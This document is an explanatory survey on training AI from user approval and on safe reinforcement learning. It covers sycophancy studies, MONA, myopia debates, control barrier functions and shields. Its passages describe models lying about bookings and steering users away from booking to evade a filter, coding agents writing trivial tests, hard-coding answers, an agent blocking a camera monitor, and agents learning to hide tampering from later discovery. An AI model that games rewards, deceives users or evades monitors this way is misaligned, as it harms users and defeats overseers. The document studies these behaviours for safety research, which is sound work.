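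Training on users' approval rewards a model for giving each user the kind of response that user approves of. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly gets 100%. An A/B test would show this as an improvement of 2 percentage points over giving everyone good advice.

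Two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores on these tests were no different from the original's. Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, which would make those replies harder to spot for someone reading only the reasoning.

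Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to fix the problem in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, although the model then did better on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. This behavior is harder to detect, and the filter let it through.

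All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, for example, users who try something harmful for the first time enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how common such users are, but the 2% result means they don't have to be common for the problem to arise. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

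### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with approval in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team examined how often a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next.

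To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. In the worst cases, Claude told people that they had proof of a conspiracy against them, or wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

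Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Risk depended heavily on the topic, with at least a moderate risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

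They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message they regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from the previous year in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average.

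Among conversations that led to actual harm, those in which users had adopted a false belief also received above-average ratings. Those in which people had acted against their values, or made judgements that weren't their own, were rated much lower. Apparently people disapproved once they recognised the harm, as the shoppers did when they learned what they had bought. But the researchers often identified these last two kinds of harm by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how they chose the cases.

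The comparison has other limits. Users who rate replies may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress might click thumbs-up because Claude was kind, even if the distorted part of the reply had no effect on the rating. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so topic alone is less likely to explain it.

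The ratings are also rough. The stronger model was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that allows a lot of confusion between mild and moderate cases. Each transcript is separate, so researchers can't follow a person from one conversation to the next. The study covers only Claude, whose users may not be typical.

Users' high approval of disempowering replies would do the most damage if developers trained on it directly. Developers usually train with a reward model instead, so the researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the number of candidates grew. So this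 reward model doesn't encourage such replies, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it doesn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled the replies was noisy, which could hide a small effect.

### Signals that arrive later

Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction. But *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should serve people's well-being, says that long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal.

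Meta's published checks on its character-chat model measure only short-term effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model. On users' prompts, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in an A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against the reward model, and now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. This threshold is a sensible defence against overoptimisation, but the A/B test lasts one week and measures how much people use the product, which flattery might well increase.

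Randomised trials can measure well-being itself. Sharma and colleagues mention two, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being from sustained use of AI. Such trials produce a result for a whole group of users, but training needs a score for each reply, so a developer would still face the credit-assignment problem of working out which replies helped.

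*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes that systems that learn from their users should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and should learn from what people do as well as what they say. A returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a problem that the user couldn't see at first, and politeness to a chatbot doesn't stop people from returning a bad purchase. The paper leaves open whether this would work over long periods of use.

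Returns and cancellations would have exposed many of the lies in Liang and colleagues' store, but these signals are less useful when advice changes what a person believes. Most of the Claude users who had taken real-world action on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. They had no purchase to return, and they might still report being satisfied in a later survey.

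## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Hindsight made the shop adviser more honest because the rater knew whether the purchase was suitable. But if a system can influence how people measure an outcome, training it on that outcome rewards it for tampering with the measurement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a method from Google DeepMind that avoids this by keeping later outcomes out of the reward. Each action instead earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

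MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. A student who helps write his own exam and makes it easy is doing this, because the easy questions earn him nothing until he answers them. Flattering a user takes only one reply, so it is single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to stop working once agents find plans that people can't understand. A long plan gives an agent time to interfere with whoever checks its work. It can also lead to unfamiliar situations, where nobody can tell whether a high reward reflects good work.

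### Two objectives

An agent trained with ordinary RL picks the action a in state s that maximises the expected value of

r(s, a) + γv(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and v(s′) is the expected return from the next state onward. An agent trained with MONA picks the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action leads to. Since the training algorithm no longer passes later rewards back to earlier actions, any foresight that training adds has to come from the overseer.

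Suppose the pump's operator can spend 0.5 on the first morning to falsify the records, so that he never has to pay for the breakdown. Ten hard days then earn him 49.5, which beats the 49 he gets from nine hard days and a gentle one. Ordinary RL, repeated over many ten-day jobs, would teach him to falsify the records. Under MONA, the 0.5 counts against him immediately and the later saving doesn't count, so he would do it only if the owner's approval were worth more than 0.5 to him. An owner who sees him altering records has no reason to approve, even without knowing his plan.

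But MONA also prevents the agent from learning about long-run effects that the overseer doesn't foresee. If the owner doesn't know that pumps wear out, he will approve of hard running, and the operator will break every pump. An operator trained by ordinary RL on accurate records would learn about the wear from the repair bills. MONA is therefore a better choice than ordinary RL when the agent can corrupt the record of outcomes more easily than the overseer's judgement, but a worse one when the records are accurate and the overseer doesn't know the long-run effects.

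If approval is perfect, meaning that A(s, a) equals the expected value of γv\*(s′), the short-sighted objective is the ideal one-step signal q\*, and the agent achieves the highest possible return. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if the approval is the return an expert would get from the next state onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because in every state it picks the action with the best prospects, which may not be the expert's choice. Unlike a potential-based bonus, however, approval doesn't cancel out over an episode, so a wrong judgement can change which policy is best.

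### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get a higher score by controlling it. An earlier theorem gives a test for this: a path of arrows must run from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something the agent is maximising.

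In ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, later states, and each state affects a reward. The agent maximises all of these rewards, so it has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, an action still affects later states, but the agent doesn't choose it to maximise later rewards. The agent therefore has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

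The theorem doesn't rule out all misbehavior. An agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The diagram also assumes that later events don't affect the approval. And an agent may do something it has no incentive to do, for example out of a habit it learned before this training began.

A short-sighted agent may still take the first step of a long hack by accident, if that step scores well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues found no general rule that a shorter horizon leads to lower returns, and hence to fewer hacks. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

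### Writing the tests, then the program

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it, each consisting of an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. A separate copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues measured the true outcome with ten to twenty good tests per problem, which they kept out of training.

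Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. They think this affected how it learned.

Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score counted towards the choice of tests. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, if the task is to count something in a list, the tests might all use an empty list, where the correct answer is 0, so a program that always returns 0 would pass. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary RL got higher scores during training, but the programs from MONA did better on the good tests.

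Some made-up scores show why. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose thorough tests score 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the model's programs pass 70% of thorough tests and all trivial ones.

| Credit for writing the tests | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted test score | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Later program score | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| Total under ordinary RL | 0.795 | 1.090 |
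| Total under MONA | 0.095 | 0.090 |

MONA probably favours thorough tests here only because the rater slightly prefers them. Filan (2025), interviewing MONA researcher David Lindner, pointed out that a trivial test can be just as correct as a thorough one, so a rater that checked only correctness would give the model no reason to avoid trivial tests. Lindner replied that the rater probably had some preference for fuller tests, although nobody had asked for it. Without that preference, he would expect the model to keep its initial habits. The team didn't test a version that rewarded only correctness.

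Lindner thinks this preference makes the experiment more realistic, because a person who isn't very good at judging tests would still find ten nearly identical ones odd. That seems fair, but it means the result depends on an overseer who at least slightly dislikes the first step of the hack. MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests, but the overseer still has to give the agent a reason to write hard ones.

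The model also found a hack that MONA doesn't address, because it takes only one step. It sometimes wrote a program that looked up the expected answer to each test, which works even if the tests are thorough. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner argues that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead people in one step than in ten.

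In another task, where models had to review loan applications without considering nationality, the model trained with ordinary RL learned to use nationality anyway and the one trained with MONA didn't. An experiment in which agents bid against each other in auctions was inconclusive, because the agents trained with ordinary RL never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### Blocking the camera

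The remaining experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode doesn't end after one box goes in, so the agent can push both into the hole.

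For example, the intended solution returns 0.94 if it takes 6 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes returns 1.80 if it takes 20 steps, so an agent with a long enough horizon will prefer the second.

For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. Blocking the camera delays the one delivery this policy would make, so it should lower the approval. The profit from a second delivery arrives too late to count. When they solved the grid exactly, the agent that looked one step ahead didn't block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did.

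They also trained neural-network agents. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the data they released. Agents trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera and collected the reward twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The difference is clear, but the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. The experiment therefore shows what short-sighted training does when the approval is correct. It doesn't test whether people could give correct approval for a task they don't know how to do.

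Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. In a gridworld, researchers can find such a horizon by trying every one and watching for a blocked camera, but a developer who can't recognise the hack can't use this method.

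### An overseer that has to learn

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's steps. One estimates the probability that a step belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

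This comparison is very uneven because the agent with learned approval trained for 1,536 steps, while the agents with exact approval trained for about a million. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps may be as few as 31 episodes. The learned-approval agent's average return was −0.36, not far above the −0.5 it would get for letting every episode run out. It had mostly not learned to push a box into the hole, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

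Heath trained his agents with learned approval for at most 3,072 steps and ran most settings only once, so his results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe or useful. With longer training, an agent could learn to do the task, or it could learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, since the classifiers are themselves proxies. To find out, someone would have to train agents with ordinary RL, exact approval and learned approval for a million steps each, with several runs per method.

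### The dispute over myopia

Researchers debated short-sighted training years before MONA. In 2020, Richard Ngo argued against it, and Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, replied.

Ngo's first objection is that short-sighted training makes the overseer, rather than the agent, responsible for predicting an action's consequences. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary RL, an overseer who isn't sure whether the email was a good idea can give it a reward of 0, wait to find out, and reward the agent then. The algorithm will pass the credit back to the email. With short-sighted training, the overseer has to judge the email when it is sent.

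He also argued that short-sighted training doesn't ensure short-sighted reasoning. The best possible approval is q\*, and an agent that wants to predict q\* accurately has to think about long-run consequences. Moreover, anyone can convert an approval function M into an ordinary reward that has the same best policy:

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A far-sighted agent with this reward gives up γ max M(s′, a′) now and expects to get that amount back by acting well from s′ onward. It therefore values action a at M(s, a), as the short-sighted agent does.

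Shah accepted that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent when both are perfect, and that short-sighted training may well produce far-sighted reasoning. He still defended short-sighted training because people make mistakes. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, but a small mistake in approval probably won't, because the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. In a well-known boat-racing game, an RL agent circled instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

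Shah pointed out that someone has to predict an action's long-run effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on it. He would rather leave this to people, perhaps with help from AI, than to an agent that may not share their idea of a good result.

Ngo thought this made approval look safer than it is. If a supervisor approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries, the agent has the same reason to seize power as an agent rewarded for berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor giving rewards could do the same. They agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can approve of actions in any way other than by estimating how good the consequences will be.

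The coding experiment gives Shah's argument some support. The rater had a known fault, since nobody had told it to check coverage, and this did much less damage under MONA than under ordinary RL. But the experiment tested only one kind of fault, in a two-step task where the overseer could understand everything. It also measured what the model did, so it doesn't settle how a model trained with MONA would reason.

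*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the difference between short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning, describes how an agent that cares only about its present reward might still act as if it were far-sighted. Pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it, but it may believe that its earlier selves reason exactly as it does. If they all press the button, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none does, each gets 0, so the agent doesn't press it. A comment on the essay argues that ordinary RL would discourage such reasoning, because it credits each action separately and pressing always gives a higher reward.

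### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who thinks ahead can make mistakes that reward a long plan. Filan asked Lindner about an example from Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. She foresees that it will sell well but not that it will contain pro-AI propaganda, so she approves the paragraph. Lindner agreed that such a harmful long-run policy could be the best one under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it.

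Filan observed that an overseer is at risk only if she foresees the high reward but not the trick that produces it. Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases of this, apart from a prediction market, where traders bet on the result and may not care how the agent gets it.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
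|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | They reject good plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | They may misjudge the plan |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The experts may foresee a high reward without mentioning the trick behind it |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
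| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Waits for the real outcome | This is ordinary RL again |

In one experiment, a frozen model finished the task and its score served as approval. The agent still optimised only one step at a time, but multi-step hacking came back because the agent had learned to steer the frozen model towards a higher score. This confirms Ngo's point that an overseer who looks at the results before approving recreates the incentives of ordinary RL.

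MONA's reliance on foresight also puts it at odds with the hindsight ratings that improved the shop adviser. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and consider foresight safer for future systems that are more capable than people. Hindsight suited the shop adviser because the shoppers couldn't see the list of features, so their foresight was poor, and the adviser couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution. Hindsight is much less useful if the agent can alter the outcome or the way people measure it.

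### Tampering that comes to light later

When developers train on outcomes, punishing tampering whenever they discover it can make the problem worse. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on what happens in the first hour after a program's release, such as the number of error reports. An agent that deletes error reports scores well. Weeks later, the company finds out, marks those episodes as failures and trains the agent on them again.

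The agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the company would discover within a few weeks. Both lessons fit the new training data equally well, but the second requires the agent to care about what people will find out weeks later. In that case, the company has lengthened the horizon of an agent it wanted for a short task.

Selection can have the same effect. Suppose that 95 of 100 agents care only about the first hour and tamper whenever it benefits them. The other five have long-term aims and behave well as long as someone might catch them. If the company discards every agent it catches tampering, it keeps the five with long-term aims.

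One objection is that companies have good reason to prevent hidden failures, since these hurt whoever relies on the agent, and some would be discovered and cause alarm. The reply is that retraining makes the visible problem disappear quickly and cheaply, so a company may not see a need to look further. The seriousness of the worry depends on whether avoiding discovery is harder to learn than honesty, and these arguments can't settle that.

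Farquhar and colleagues have a similar concern about training an agent against a monitor that misses some bad behaviour. They compare it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, discovering bad behaviour later can't lower the credit for an earlier action, so this pressure to avoid discovery doesn't arise. But if a developer later lowers the approval for actions that turned out badly, approval depends on outcomes again.

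### Choosing between trained agents

Choosing between whole agents can restore a long-run incentive even if every action gets only short-sighted credit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) with population-based training, which trains several learners at once. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's training settings.

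In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Defecting earns more reward now, while cooperating improves the next round. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, which short-sighted training is supposed to prevent.

Suppose defecting adds 1 to this round's reward and cooperating adds 3 to the next round's. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects earns 10 and one that always cooperates earns 27. Training within each round favours defecting. But an outer loop that compares ten-round totals will copy the agents that cooperate, even though the reward and the discount factor stay the same.

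Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms generally behaved as intended, but adding population-based training often produced the far-sighted behaviour. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, also sometimes failed their tests. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not guarantee a short-sighted agent.

They also simulated a news service whose recommendations change what users are interested in. With population-based training, users' interests changed earlier, faster and further. The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so the results show that an outer loop can increase it, but not how strong it is in reality.

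The proposed remedy moves each learner between several copies of the environment, so that it isn't there to benefit from its earlier investments. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

If a company trains several versions of an agent with MONA and keeps the one with the best results after three months, it is running an outer optimization loop by hand. Choosing among only a few versions selects much less strongly than population-based training does, but it still selects on the late measurements that MONA leaves out. The company can't easily stop doing this, because it needs some way to check whether the agent is any good.

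### The price in performance

An agent trained with MONA won't learn harmful plans that its overseer can't understand, except by accident, but it also won't learn brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which it won. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood how good it was, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it.

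Filan thinks the example is too pessimistic. Lee Sedol took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and people can often see the point of a strange opening by looking about ten moves ahead. Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it can surpass the amateur. Lindner likes the idea, and he expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers because judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

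In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team did in its experiment. The team had hoped for more realistic tests, but the models weren't yet good enough at long tasks for RL to work.

Anyone who uses MONA also has to decide how much an agent may do in one step, before the overseer judges it. Lindner notes that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA because it optimises one reply at a time, yet chatbots still learn to flatter. An agent that works for a day between judgements could complete a hack in one step. Shorter steps leave less room for this, but the overseer has to make more judgements, each about a smaller part of the plan. Lindner recommends the longest step in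 which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people can't undo. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short that step would have to be for systems far more capable than people.

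## Safety constraints and the braking car

MONA relies on an overseer's foresight, which may be poor. For some machines, a designer can instead use physics to calculate what will happen, and from that set a limit that the machine must stay within at every moment. A car heading for a wall is a simple example.

The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s each second. Stopping from speed v at a braking rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, so this car needs 900/12 = 75 metres. Suppose an alarm sounds 50 metres from the wall and the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible. Over 50 metres, braking lowers the square of the speed by 2 × 6 × 50 = 600, from 900 to 300, so the car hits the wall at about 17 m/s.

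The alarm worked and the driver responded to it, but the crash had become unavoidable 25 metres earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) distinguishes states that are within the permitted limits from states from which a system can still recover. Moving the alarm back to 75 metres would fix the problem at this speed. But at 40 m/s the car needs 133 metres to stop, so the alarm would be too late, and at 10 m/s it needs only about 8, so the alarm would sound far too early.

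A better signal is the margin

h = distance − v²/(2a)

The quantity h is the distance that would be left between the car and the wall if the driver braked fully from now on. For a car that needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s, h is 25 when the wall is 100 metres away and −25 when it is 50 metres away. The car can calculate h from its present distance and speed, yet h shows whether it can still stop in time, much as the optimal value function shows how much future reward is still achievable.

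### A condition for every moment

If the car brakes at rate b, the margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a)

A coasting car loses v metres of margin every second, while full braking keeps the margin constant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, review a general theory of such margins. The designer picks a function h that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every state under consideration, at least one available action satisfies

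dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller.

For the car, the condition works out as b ≥ a(1 − αh/v). With α at 0.5 per second and the car at 30 m/s, the least braking allowed is:

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 175 m | 100 m | None, and the car may even accelerate |
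| 135 m | 60 m | None |
| 115 m | 40 m | 2 m/s² |
| 95 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

At h = 0 the car has to brake fully, and it can always do so, so some action satisfies the condition in every state it reaches.

A car that satisfies the condition at every moment stays safe indefinitely. To see why, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls. Therefore

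h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

A margin that starts at 100 metres is still at least 37 metres after two seconds. It can approach zero but can't become negative, and the car has room to stop as long as the margin isn't negative.

Some earlier versions of the theory required that the margin never shrink. Under that rule, this car would have to brake fully even if the wall were a kilometre away.

Ames and colleagues also describe a filter that enforces the condition while changing the driver's commands as little as possible. If the driver is coasting 95 metres from the wall, the filter brakes at 4 m/s², but if the driver is already braking at 5 m/s², it does nothing.

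For a more complicated machine, the designer can choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and define h as the worst value the safety measure would reach during it. For the car, the closest approach to the wall under full braking gives exactly the margin above. But the designer often has to simulate the manoeuvre, which becomes computationally difficult as the number of variables grows.

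The same theory can turn a requirement about the end of a movement into one that applies throughout the movement. A robot walking on stepping stones falls if it misses a stone by a few centimetres, but its foot lands only at the end of each step. Ames and colleagues describe simulations in which the moving foot must stay inside one imaginary circle and outside another. The region between the circles leads to the stone, so a foot that stays in it lands on the stone.

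### What the guarantee needs

The proof holds only if the formula matches the real car. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a driver who waits until the calculated margin is zero begins braking at 75 metres but needs 112.5 metres to stop, and hits the wall at 17 m/s, as with the alarm. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to cases where the real dynamics differ somewhat from the model. Ames and colleagues note that if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, the condition drives it back in. But a car already braking as hard as it can cannot regain margin. A designer who wants this protection has to keep some braking in reserve, for instance by using 5 m/s² in the formula when the brakes can manage 6 m/s².

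The car also has to measure distance and speed accurately and react quickly. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 5 metres, a driver who brakes at the last moment hits the wall at nearly 8 m/s. With a half-second delay, the speed at impact is about 13 m/s.

The machine must also have enough control to satisfy the condition. A common rule for following another car is to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it, which suggests the margin h = distance − 1.8v, where v is the following car's speed. But suppose that car approaches a stationary one at 30 m/s. When h reaches zero, the cars are 54 metres apart, and the moving car would have to brake at about 17 m/s² to keep h from falling further. The 1.8-second margin is therefore a valid barrier function only if the brakes have no limit.

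*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) found a milder version of this problem in simulated cruise control. A controller using the simple margin kept the right distance but exceeded a comfort limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration. With a margin that accounted for the limit, the car began braking earlier and met both requirements. The paper left open how to construct such margins for machines in general.

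Finally, a safety constraint requires someone to know which states are unsafe. A formula for braking before a wall doesn't protect a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Penalties for side effects are meant to prevent damage that nobody has listed.

### Putting a cap on average harm

When a designer can't write down a barrier function, an agent can learn from experience which behaviour does harm. In constrained RL, the agent receives a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for each collision. It has to maximise its expected return J_R while keeping its expected total cost J_C at or below a cap d.

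The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of harm. For a given λ, the agent looks for the policy with the highest L. The training program then compares the measured cost with the cap and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent does too much harm and falls while it does less than the cap allows.

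Suppose a warehouse robot with a top speed of 5 m/s earns 10s a day when it drives at speed s, and bumps into things s² times a day on average. The cap is 4 bumps a day. Without a price on bumps, the robot drives at top speed. With a price of λ, its best speed is 5/λ, up to that limit:

| Price λ | Speed | Bumps a day | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m/s | 25 | Rises |
| 2.5 | 2 m/s | 4 | Stays the same |
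| 5 | 1 m/s | 1 | Falls |

With η = 0.1, a penalty that starts at 1 jumps to 3.1, falls to 2.96 and then 2.85, and settles towards 2.5. The owner of the pump had to guess his charge, and the weights in a surrogate index come from past data. With a safety constraint, the designer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the penalty that keeps harm to that level.

This is an advantage, but the penalty doesn't always settle. With η = 1, it keeps swinging between about 1.5 and 8.3. The robot creeps along while the penalty is high, which lowers the penalty, and then speeds up again. In some rounds it has more than 10 bumps a day. The long-run average is still 4 bumps a day, because the penalty would otherwise keep rising or falling, so someone who checked only the average wouldn't notice the swings. In real training, the agent also takes time to adapt to each new penalty,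 which can cause swings even when η is small.

The agent also has to do harm before the penalty rises. The robot in the example has 25 bumps a day in the first round, and the penalty rises only because of them. This is acceptable in a simulation but not in a warehouse full of people.

### What an average can hide

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG*, a paper on safe RL, that constrained RL is often unsuitable where safety is critical, because it limits harm only in expectation. If a robot with 4 bumps every day meets a cap on average damage, so does one that does no damage for 999 days and damage worth 4,000 bumps on the thousandth.

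A designer can avoid part of this problem by giving every episode with a disaster a cost of 1, however severe it is. The cap then limits the probability of a disaster. But a cap of 0.05 allows one in 20 episodes to end in disaster, and rare disasters are hard to count. If one episode in 10,000 ends in disaster, 1,000 test episodes will probably contain none.

Late harms are even easier to hide if the agent discounts costs as it discounts rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by not discounting the time before a violation, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

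### Shields

Another approach is to use a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or changes unsafe ones. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield can remove unsafe choices from a list of possible actions. For continuous actions such as steering, it can replace the agent's choice with the nearest safe one, as the braking filter does.

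Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to avoid breaking safety rules. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, a shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the probability is too high, the backup policy acts instead. In the car example, the shield checks whether the car could still stop if it carried on for one more moment and then braked fully.

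The designer divides a total allowed risk among the steps, so a total of 1% over 100 steps might give each step 0.01%. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the first state is safe enough and the shield estimates the risks correctly, the agent stays within the total no matter what the task policy proposes. A badly trained task policy may therefore achieve nothing, but it shouldn't cause extra disasters.

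The task policy also has to learn from blocked actions, or it may keep proposing them. RECREG gives a blocked action a value of zero, which makes it unattractive as long as rewards are never negative. If every allowed action earned a negative reward, zero would be the highest value. The task policy would then learn to propose the blocked action, although the shield would still block it.

### From Safety Gym to 2026

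OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and it became a standard test for constrained RL. A simulated vehicle has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli still use it, but with a much newer learning algorithm, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. They compared DreamerV3 without a constraint, with a Lagrangian penalty, and with RECREG's shield. Each entry gives the average return and then the violation rate:

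| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle, hazards | 22.2, 5.6% | 19.1, 1.1% | 17.3, 0.5% |
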